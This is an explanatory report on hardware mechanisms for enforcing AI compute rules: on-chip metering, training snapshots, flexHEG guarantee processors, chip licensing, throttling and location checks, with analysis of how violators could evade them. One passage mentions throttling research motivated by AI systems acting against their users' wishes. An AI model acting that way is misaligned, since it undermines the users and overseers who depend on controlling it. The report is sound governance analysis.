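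Ansari grades mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip metering is graded "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The grade covers several designs, some much more ambitious than existing counters, so a cooperative company could probably use the counters it has sooner than the grade suggests. The grade better fits a meter that regulators could trust on a chip held by a hostile party. Ansari notes that CNAS expected such a meter to take another four years after its development to become widespread.

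### Snapshots and replayed training

Shavit proposed a record based on the model itself. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights into slices called shards and put one on each chip. The firmware would briefly pause the chip, copy its shard to storage that the operator controls, and save a hash of the shard in memory that only the firmware can write to. These snapshots would happen at random moments, because an operator who could predict them could load harmless weights just before each one. They would be rare, and Shavit's calculations assume an average of one every ten days on each chip.

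A regulator can't learn from a hash alone how the weights were produced. But the training data, the settings and the random starting point almost completely determine the millions or billions of values in a shard. Shavit would therefore require the developer to keep a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints). The developer would give the regulator hashes of the transcript and keep the contents.

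Inspectors then choose some of the developer's chips at random. They confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript of the run that produced it.

Repeating a whole run to test its transcript would cost as much as the original. Instead, the regulator picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the weights W(i), it repeats *k* training steps with the recorded data, obtains its own result W′(i+k), and compares this with the developer's checkpoint W(i+k). The segment passes if

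‖ W(i+k) − W′(i+k) ‖ < ε

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. The small allowance ε is necessary because hardware noise makes two repetitions of the same training drift apart.

This work takes place on a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real transcript there, and the cluster checks it against the hashes. The cluster can then calculate the run's total number of operations and compare it with 10^25.

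The regulator gets the result of the comparison without seeing the data or the weights. Unlike a performance counter, the same transcript could also support rules such as a ban on certain training data or a limit on the model's score in a test of dangerous skills.

#### How many inspections it would take

The regulator doesn't have to inspect every chip, because a single incriminating snapshot exposes the run. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, secretly trains a model using twice the legal limit of about 10^25 operations. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are incriminating, since the company could lawfully have stopped at the limit.

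If the second half takes 30 days at full speed, it occupies about 3,800 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to examine *s* chips, where

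1 − (1 − 0.036)^s ≥ 0.9

which gives about 63 chips a month. Shavit puts the yearly figure at 771. In practice the number could be lower, because a run at 40 per cent of peak speed would need more chips to finish in the same time, and about 24 inspections a month would then be enough.

Shavit also estimated how much inspection it would take to catch such a run anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. There are now more chips than he assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million by the research group Epoch AI. At the same speed per chip, that would roughly double the number of inspections, which an international agency could still manage.

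#### What remains unsolved

The scheme depends on a test that can distinguish a true transcript from a forgery, and no reliable test exists. Shavit based the replay on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method for showing that someone trained a particular model. Other researchers have since published ways to fool it. The regulator's task is harder because a developer hiding an illegal run knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

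Shavit suggests requiring every training run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. This would expose a developer who falsely claimed that a snapshot showed only random starting weights from a run that had not yet begun. It would also expose a developer who reported one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped.

Rules could also require the developer to submit a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what a later snapshot will contain. This is difficult in some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the training data doesn't exist in advance. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models.

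The firmware also cannot easily distinguish neural-network training from unrelated work such as weather modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. The scheme would then show only that no illegal training took place on the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored, and a determined violator would use the others.

Ansari rates proof-of-training methods as "requires R&D". More recent work relies on them without showing that they are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four included cryptographic proof of training and three included rerunning declared workloads. They expect these methods to be enough when combined with resident inspectors, cameras, on-chip checks and measurements of power and network traffic, but they did not test this. Their fallback is to cut the power to the building,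 which would work even if no one solves the forgery problem.

### A separate guarantee processor

The flexHEG design moves the checking to a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call it a guarantee processor. The two would share a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor controls. Outsiders could audit the guarantee processor more easily than the AI chip because it is small and contains few trade secrets.

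Petrie and Aarne also have a solution to double counting. Each interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to the data it holds, and not just one running total. The count proceeds as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. As the chip works, the interlock raises the count for that session.
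3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

In the earlier example, chip B receives the entry "A: 2,000" and adds "B: 1,000". When chip B sends back its result, chip A already has an entry for itself, so it adds only chip B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the gigabytes that chips in a training run routinely exchange.

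The developer could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model, clearing the chips and loading the model again as ordinary data. The new log would start at zero even though the model had already been trained for months. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data and require an auditor to vouch for the rest. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data older than a set age. If that age were three months and each run were capped at 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 by restarting would take at least 30 months.

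The system also has to confirm that the AI chip performed the operations in the log. The guarantee processor could do this by recomputing a random portion of the results and comparing them with the chip's. Checking one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

At the end, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which can be as brief as a statement that a model's training stayed below 10^25 operations. The developer decides whether to show the certificate to anyone, and can show it to a regulator without handing over the code, data or weights.

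Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call these records "receipts" and explain how they could help show what chips were not used for. If receipts account for everything a set of chips did in a month, including time spent idle, the owner can prove that none of them trained an AI model. A weather service suspected of training one could offer this proof without revealing its simulations. The proof covers only chips in the scheme, so the regulator would still need to know whether the owner had others.

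Ansari grades the guarantee processor's claims "requires R&D", the same as the other two methods. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were building a demonstration unit from standard parts for less than $5,000, without trying to meet all the security requirements. They were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that if a chipmaker built the system into its products, those products would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in leading AI development. Even if work had begun that month, this would happen in about 2029 at the earliest, well after their target of 2027. They therefore recommend modifying the network card, which other manufacturers can supply and which already handles traffic between servers. Chips within the same server exchange data without using this card, so a modified card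 would have to treat those chips as a unit or read their memory directly.

### When the check and the purpose come apart

A check based on a perfectly accurate measurement can still flag lawful work or pass the harmful work that the rule was meant to prevent.

Classifying jobs by their patterns could easily flag lawful work. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs in a month and 50 of them are AI training. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would identify about 48 of the 50, but it would also flag about 48 of the other 950, so half of its alarms would be false.

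An operator might not want to disprove an alarm by revealing what it was doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead create a small, innocent job that sets off the same alarm. That would show that the alarm can be wrong, but not that it was wrong this time.

A compute threshold similarly flags some large models that turn out to be harmless. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models each year. One study Ansari cites recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

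Fine-tuning is the clearest example of harmful work that passes. It means training an existing model a little further, usually on specialised data, to change what it does. Ansari summarises research by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original model.

A group could download a freely available model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and spend another 5 × 10^22 training it to break into computer networks. At the rate worked out above, that would take 48 chips one month. The chips' counters would correctly show 0.5 per cent of the threshold.

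Snapshots would be little help in finding such a small run. By Shavit's figures, inspectors would need to examine 24,300 chips a year instead of 771 to catch a run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10^23 operations) among 100,000 chips. The group's run is a sixth the size of GPT-3's. Shavit acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover fine-tuning.

If the original model came with a signed log, a guarantee processor could continue the count from there, but a model trained on ordinary chips has no such log. Even a complete count would come to 9.05 × 10^24, which is still below the limit, so the group would get its hacking tool even though the chips had applied the rule correctly.

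Ansari describes another way around the threshold besides fine-tuning. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases that model, and uses its answers to train a smaller one that stays below. A flexHEG log could expose this if it treated the teacher's answers as part of the smaller model's history, but a plain counter on the smaller run could not.

Another gap involves systems that combine several specialised networks and send each input to whichever one suits it. If a developer trains these networks separately, the chips cannot easily detect that they belong to the same system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform less well when its networks are small, which would limit what a developer could gain by cheating. They also suggest looking for many similar runs at the same time.

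The obvious response to fine-tuning is to lower the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 operations and requires monitoring of training runs from 10^22. The hacking group's run would be legal under these limits but subject to monitoring.

A threshold of 10^22 operations would also catch a great deal of other work. About ten chips, little more than a single server, can perform that many operations in a month, and many universities and small companies have that much equipment. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would "significantly disrupt" harmless academic and business projects. The critics who want 10^26 are trying to spare harmless projects, while the drafters who chose 10^22 were trying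 to catch small dangerous models, and no single threshold can do both.

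## How can a chip stop a violation before it happens?

When its readings show that an operator is about to break a rule, a chip can warn the operator, require confirmation, slow down, refuse the job or stop altogether. These responses run from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones prevent more kinds of accidental violation, but they do more damage when the reading or the rule is wrong.

### From a warning to a shutdown

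A warning helps an operator who has lost track of a total or a date if somebody reads it in time. If a scheduling program extends a training run at three in the morning, the run may cross the threshold of 10^25 operations before staff arrive and see the warning.

If the chips require confirmation, the run waits until a person approves the extension. This works well against slips such as an extra zero in a setting, because the person has to look at the number again. It does little against false beliefs, since an engineer who wrongly thinks that the threshold leaves out repeated operations will judge the total lawful and approve the extension.

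A second person might catch that mistake. Some proposals go further and would let a large training run start only after several organisations had cryptographically signed it. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and grades it "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't reply.

Slowing the chip is useful against violations that build up over time. Suppose a 30-day run would reach the threshold on its last day, and the chips drop to a fifth of their normal speed once the run is 95 per cent complete. The remaining 1.5 days of work then take 7.5 days, which gives the developer six more days to notice. Slowing helps less when any use breaks the rule, as with a chip in a country where nobody may operate it.

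To block a job before it starts, the chip needs information about what the job will do. In a method Petrie and Aarne call static declaration, the developer submits a complete description of the job's mathematical operations and data transfers beforehand. The guarantee processor (the separate checking processor in the flexHEG design) examines the description, then confirms during the run that the AI chip is doing what the developer declared. A developer who had misjudged the size of a run would find out before using any computing power.

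Static declaration works only if the steps are fixed in advance. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which the network sends each piece of input to a few of its many parts. Which parts it uses depends on the data, so the developer can't list the steps beforehand. Even in theory, no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, so none can always predict how many operations a program will perform.

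Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this limitation matters for AI work. In their alternative, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor checks the growing record against the rule. This can halt a run that exceeds the rule's limit, but it can't reject the run at the start.

Stopping the chip requires no understanding of the job, so it is the natural response to a rule about who may use a chip. The most detailed designs work this way, but they also stop every lawful job on the chip.

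### An operating licence from issue to lapse

CNAS (2024) compares operating licences for chips to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how a simple version could run on chips that customers already own:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, through a web portal or even by email. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
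2. The regulator writes a small file for each chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
3. When the chip starts, it checks the file in four ways. The identity number must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must fit the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
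4. If the file passes, the chip permanently records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks in its memory for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no more computation until someone supplies one.

Petrie calls this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. Somebody can carry the file to it.

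The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100, the licence would last about eight days. If a company's permission to use its chips ended in June, it could not accidentally keep them running into September, because the regulator would stop issuing licences and the last one would soon run out.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the design only has to switch chips on or off. The licence therefore limits how long a chip runs, regardless of what it does. It could not by itself enforce a threshold of 10^25 operations.

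The length of a licence depends partly on the chip's memory. To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the chip has to record used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite. The most secure choice is microscopic fuses, which can each be changed only once, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year working life. Longer licences use fewer fuses but let a chip run longer after the regulator decides it should stop.

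In Petrie's design, a chip also loses any unused allowance when it loses power. This inconveniences an operator who restarts a server after a crash, but it helps prevent one of the accidents discussed earlier. Moving a rack to another country means unplugging it, so its chips start up at the new site with no allowance left from their previous licence.

However, Petrie also suggests storing several licences on each chip so that work isn't interrupted. Chips with spare licences would load the next one at the new site and keep running. To prevent the accident, the regulator would have to issue licences one at a time, or the chip would need a way to check its location.

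RAND's version of offline licensing is milder. It cuts a chip with a lapsed licence to 1 per cent of its computing performance, according to Ansari. Staff could still test the chip or save unfinished work, which they could not do if it halted completely. A training run that normally takes a month would take more than eight years on the same chips. But 10,000 lapsed chips would have as much computing power as 100 working ones.

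Parts of this system already exist. RAND pointed to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that turns on features of Intel's chips for customers who pay for them. NVIDIA's software licensing system works at disconnected sites. An administrator downloads licences from a website and loads them by hand. NVIDIA's system restricts only the software, but the paperwork for licensing chips would be similar.

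The missing part is the firmware that would tie an AI chip's operation to a regulator's signature. Petrie thought a basic version would take about three months and a more robust one about six. He based this estimate on public documents suggesting that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, though it was unclear how much protected memory the chip had free. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D".

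Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, called for time-limited licensing of AI chips and for countries to cooperate on it in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). His main aim was to stop smuggling.

Petrie accepts that the firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attack, but relies on the cost of repeating such an attack on thousands of chips as a deterrent.

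### Limiting which chips can work together

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, lets each chip run at full speed but restricts its connections. Chips on a pre-approved list can exchange data quickly with one another, but their links to any other chip are slow. The mechanism resembles the groups capped at 256 chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023.

This would prevent a mistake in building a cluster. Suppose a technician joins two approved groups of 256 chips without realising that the larger cluster needs separate permission. The link between the groups would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training, and the technician would soon notice. The fixed set also needs no renewals, so a forgotten deadline can't stop lawful work. But a complete set would still work normally if it were delivered to the wrong buyer.

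Maintenance is likely to cause problems, because data centres have to replace chips that fail. A replacement would have only slow links to its neighbours until an authorised person added it to the list. An operator might add the wrong chip if the process were too easy, but a harder process could leave a group short of chips while the operator waited for approval.

The bigger problem is that training may come to need less communication. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, the bureau's cap lengthened a full exchange of updates from 0.4 seconds to 200 seconds. If the chips exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, those 200 seconds would average 0.4 seconds a step, the same delay as exchanging at every step over the fast link.

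Training methods that communicate less often are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, and the methods may not work as well for the largest ones. Still, Ansari found no published analysis of what cap would block the most advanced training while allowing lawful scientific computing. The H100 already has the fast links that a fixed set of chips would need, but the restriction on outside links has only been proposed, and Ansari grades it "speculative".

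### Authorisation blocks throughout the chip

A licence check in firmware is a single point of failure, because anyone who defeats it controls the whole chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon. Each authorisation block (Petrie's "security block") performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block has no valid licence, it stops doing that work and the chip's results become useless.

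Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It then generates a large random number and passes it to the authorising body, usually through the chip's owner. If the body approves, it signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds the amount stated in the licence to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

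This arrangement is a dead-man's switch, which shuts a machine down unless someone keeps signalling that it may run. Petrie thinks it is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. To shut the chip down, the authorising body only has to stop sending licences.

The random number also fixes the problem that stored licences caused in the 2024 design. Each licence matches one number, and the blocks generate new numbers each time the chip starts. If a company moves a rack without permission, the chips can't resume work until the authorising body approves a new request. The body could still approve it by mistake, especially if it approves thousands of requests a day automatically.

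The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would also hold no secret keys for an attacker to extract, because checking a signature requires only a public key.

Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack because one success is enough. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same to the next chip. The design is mainly meant to resist a well-funded group secretly trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a government that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

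That argument assumes that the blocks don't share a flaw. Ten thousand copies of one design would all share any mistake in it, so Petrie recommends putting several independently designed types on each chip. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work, and a chipmaker can't correct manufactured circuits the way it can correct firmware. If the authorising body lost every copy of its private keys, the chips would stop permanently.

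The design has not been built and, like a built-in guarantee processor, would require a new generation of chips. The 2024 firmware design is much weaker, but it could be added to chips already in use.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

All of the licensing designs switch between two states. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University look for ways to slow a chip by an adjustable amount while it is running. They worry more about AI systems that act against their users' wishes than about careless operators, but a regulatory meter could use the same controls.

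The researchers tested their ideas on a simulated Nvidia A100. The workloads came from current language models answering requests. A model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, then writes its answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. The researchers restricted one part of the chip's memory system at a time, in steps down to an eighth of its normal capacity or speed, and recorded how much performance fell.

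Three of the four controls they chose act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all of the chip's processing units share. The fourth acts on the smaller memories inside those units. The table gives the performance loss at the deepest setting and the number of one-bit storage cells each control would add to the chip.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added storage cells |
|---|---|---|---|
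| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to the units' own memories | 63% | 17% | none |

Shrinking the cache makes the chip read prompts more slowly but barely affects how fast it writes answers, while a longer delay does the reverse. An operator or regulator could therefore slow one kind of work and leave most of the rest alone. The team set aside the simpler option of lowering the chip's clock speeds because it slows all the work on the chip. Processors of this kind can normally lower their clock speeds already to manage power.

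The controls also act quickly. Limiting access to the units' own memories brought the chip to a new steady speed within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the cache took longest, at about 80,000 cycles, because old data stays until new data replaces it. The paper gives this as 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed it states, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be short enough for a training run that lasts weeks.

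These figures come from simulation, and nobody has built the controls into a chip. The workloads were inference, so the results don't show how much the controls would slow training, which compute thresholds cover. Even at the deepest setting, none of the four controls alone cut performance by more than 80 per cent, whereas RAND's lapsed chip loses 99 per cent. Ma and Forzani also leave open who or what would trigger the slowdown, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip itself. Their controls could provide a cheap, adjustable way to slow an honest operator's chips, but a regulator would still need a reliable meter to determine when the slowdown should start.

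### Changing the rule, and who has to sign

A chip that enforces rules also needs a way to receive new ones. In the flexHEG design, each new version of the rules arrives as an update that several parties have signed. In Petrie and Aarne's code for checking an update, the guarantee processor computes a hash of the update, counts the valid signatures from different parties on its list, and accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* parties have signed.

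If the list contains seven governments and five must sign, any five can change the rule over the objections of the other two, and any three can block a change. Requiring more signatures better protects each government against rules it dislikes, but makes urgent corrections slower to approve.

Petrie and Aarne would therefore require different majorities for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range, such as raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, might need fewer signatures. An update could also change the list of signatories or how many must sign the next update, so the first signatories could decide who holds this power later.

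An operator who prefers the old rule might not install the new one. Petrie and Aarne solve this by combining updates with operating licences. Each licence states the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, and a chip with an older version stops until its operator installs the update. An operator can still keep the old rule until the current licence runs out, so if licences last three months, a new rule could take three months to reach every chip. Shorter licences would speed this up, but operators would have to renew them more often.

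Who signs depends on whose rule it is. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) addresses international agreements and aims to ensure that "only agreed-upon restrictions are deployed". For export controls, Petrie's 2024 paper doesn't name the regulator but argues against letting chipmakers approve licences, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing a customer. It suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, could sign each licence, so that someone who stole one key could not issue licences.

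But the chipmaker could still override the regulator in that design. It signs the firmware that holds the regulator's public key, so it could issue a version with a different key or no licence check. A regulator would have to trust the company not to do this, or have the chip require the regulator's signature on firmware as well as the company's.

Governments may also refuse to buy chips that foreigners can switch off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown and rates the idea "speculative" on political grounds, a lower rating than the one for the technology. Several proposals would share the power to shut down chips among countries, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

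Petrie and Aarne describe a partial solution, a fallback set of rules that would always let the chip run at reduced speed or better, whatever the signatories decided later. This would protect a buyer from a complete shutdown. However, the signatories would lose most of their control if the guaranteed speed were too high, and the buyer would gain little if it were too low. The guarantee is also only useful if the fallback rules can't be changed, so nobody could fix a security flaw in them without the users' cooperation.

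### What "impossible" can mean

Some of these proposals aim to make violations impossible. The flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set that goal but rated the system's parts between 2 and 6 on a standard nine-point scale of technological readiness. The goal was for all of them to reach at least 7. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed the flexHEG system among the designs without one.

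For preventing accidents, "impossible" can mean just that the operator cannot do the forbidden thing with the controls available. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer can reach the chip only through a software framework with a limited set of commands. If the framework has no command for a certain operation, some forbidden jobs become "impossible to implement", so no typing error or misunderstanding by the developer could start one. This holds only if the framework is the only way to reach the chip and has no security flaws, and Petrie and Aarne warn that existing tools such as PyTorch were not written with that kind of security in mind.

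Few of the other designs are this strict. A chip under Petrie's firmware licence can't compute at all once its allowance is gone, but under RAND's design a chip whose licence has lapsed can still compute slowly, and a chip in a fixed set can still train with chips outside the set over a slow link. A chip that requires confirmation will do anything its operator confirms.

A confirmation step leaves the action possible but requires a deliberate override. It can prevent most slips if the override takes some thought. If engineers see the same message every day and the correct answer is always "yes", they will soon approve it without reading it. An override that requires a reason and a second person's approval is harder to do out of habit, but it will not help if both people have misunderstood the rule.

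Even the strictest design restricts only the operator. The regulator can issue a licence to anyone, and the signatories can change the rule. Their mistakes can cause at least four kinds of accident that the chip can't prevent:

- **A wrong rule.** If programmers enter 10^26 where the law says 10^25, every chip with that version will allow runs ten times too large and report that they complied.
- **A wrong licence.** A clerk may approve the wrong company or mistype a chip's identity number. The signature will still be valid, so the chip will accept the licence. GlobalFoundries' unlicensed shipments began with a similar data-entry error, and a digital signature would not have corrected it.
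- **An out-of-date list.** If the government bans a company on Tuesday, chips that received an eight-day licence on Monday could run for another week. A list of approved chips goes out of date in the same way when a data centre replaces a failed one.
- **A faulty update.** An operator's mistake affects one cluster, whereas a mistake in an update can reach every chip that installs it.

A faulty update could also be hard to reverse. The version counter, which is meant to stop dishonest operators from reinstalling flawed firmware, also prevents an honest operator from returning to the last version that worked. The operator must wait for the chipmaker to write, test and sign a repair and, under a multi-party scheme, for enough of the governments to sign it too.

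Protection against tampering can itself cause accidents. One of the memo's options would destroy the chip if its backup power failed, so that an attacker could not disable the protection by cutting the power. But the chip could then be destroyed during shipping if its battery ran out.

None of these designs is certain to withstand every attacker either. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga supports rewarding companies that build such features but says all of them carry some risk of circumvention, especially by governments. Burga would therefore allow extra exports of the more secure chips to allied and neutral countries, but not to China or Russia. Under the draft rule in the proposal, the features would have to be "costly to circumvent", for example by making the cost of removing them rise with the number of chips.

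## How is a chip's location checked, and who requires it?

Of the rules people have proposed building into AI chips, the location rule is closest to everyday use. Nvidia already offers software that reports where its processors are, and in November 2026 it said it would require some overseas customers to run it. Congress is close to requiring a location check on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to locate a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because an operator can route a computer's traffic through a machine in another country. The leading proposals therefore measure how long a message takes to travel.

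### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works as follows:

1. A regulator or chipmaker sets up a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.
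5. The server uses the round-trip time to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, the distance *d* satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. A reply after 4 milliseconds (ms) means the chip is at most 600 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, so if the message went entirely by fibre, the limit is about 400 km. A cautious regulator would use 600 km, since an operator could send the message part of the way by radio, which travels at almost the full speed of light. A reply after 30 ms means the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km.

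Suppose a chip is licensed to run in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A 4 ms reply proves that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A 30 ms reply proves very little, because the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km of Singapore, which is about as far as Beijing. The reply has to arrive within about 13 ms to rule out Hainan.

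The method is much harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about 0.9 ms to show that it is outside China. That time includes signing the number, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the calculated maximum distance. Adding servers in other directions can help, because the chip must be inside the circles around all of them.

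#### What a slow reply means

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because nothing can make a distant chip look closer as long as it signs its own replies. A slow reply should count as inconclusive, because network congestion can delay the reply of a chip that is where it should be as much as distance delays the reply of a smuggled one.

Repeating the test deals with most ordinary congestion, since the server needs only one fast reply. If congestion delays one reply in five and the delays are independent, the chance that ten replies in a row are late is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But some delays are not independent. If a network company routes all traffic between two neighbouring cities through a distant exchange, every reply will be slow until someone sets up a closer server or changes the route.

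#### What a cheat could do

An operator might put a relay next to the landmark server to receive the random number quickly, but the relay couldn't sign the number. It would have to forward it to the real chip and wait for the reply. In the alleged server scheme, a signed reply alone would not have shown where the chip was, but a reply from China would have arrived too late to pass for one from Southeast Asia.

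Someone who extracted the chip's private key could defeat the check by putting the key in an ordinary computer near the server. Physical key extraction threatens every other use of attestation too. A simpler way to cheat is to pass the check and move the chip the next day, so the server has to repeat the check regularly.

The simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The chip then doesn't reply, but neither does a lawful chip in a crate, on a repair bench or at an offline secure site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that delay-based checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage. This is a serious limit because smugglers often divert chips before installation.

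IAPS suggests checking location with timed replies first, then sending an inspector or asking for a live video tour if something looks wrong. A video tour costs less than a visit, but the operator can stage it or generate the footage with AI.

### Tests and cost estimates

The main technical evidence is a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which can already prove its identity cryptographically. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. This suggests that a regulator could rent many of its landmark servers instead of building them.

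*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), cites the H100 demonstrations as a reason to adopt the method. The demonstrations support the claim that existing chips can answer a timed challenge. A regulator would also need to know how often chips in their declared locations fail the challenge across thousands of data centres with different networks, and Transformer's account doesn't give that error rate.

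The most widely quoted cost estimates come from a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne at IAPS. As Transformer reports them, a firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the system might be ready in as little as six months. It would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Spread over a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year. These estimates cover only firmware and servers. Investigating chips that failed to prove their location would cost extra, and the amount would depend on the error rate, for which there is no figure.

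The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the options in September 2026. CSET found timed signals cheaper than site inspections or sworn company statements, according to Infobae, which was relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*. *MIT Technology Review* also described timed signals as the hardest of the three to evade. Infobae doesn't give the cost figures, but the ranking is plausible because one server can check thousands of chips a day, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

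Supporters sometimes claim more precision than the physics easily allows. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign paper *The Chip Security Act* says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). For a single server to set that limit, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.5 ms, including the time taken to sign it. This precision would therefore require a server very close to the data centre, or several servers with overlapping circles. Most export rules only require knowing which country the chip is in, which is usually much easier to check.

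### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia developed its own location software in 2025. TRT World reported that December that the software would be an optional update and would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It would use the chips' confidential-computing functions, which create the trusted execution environments described earlier. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026.

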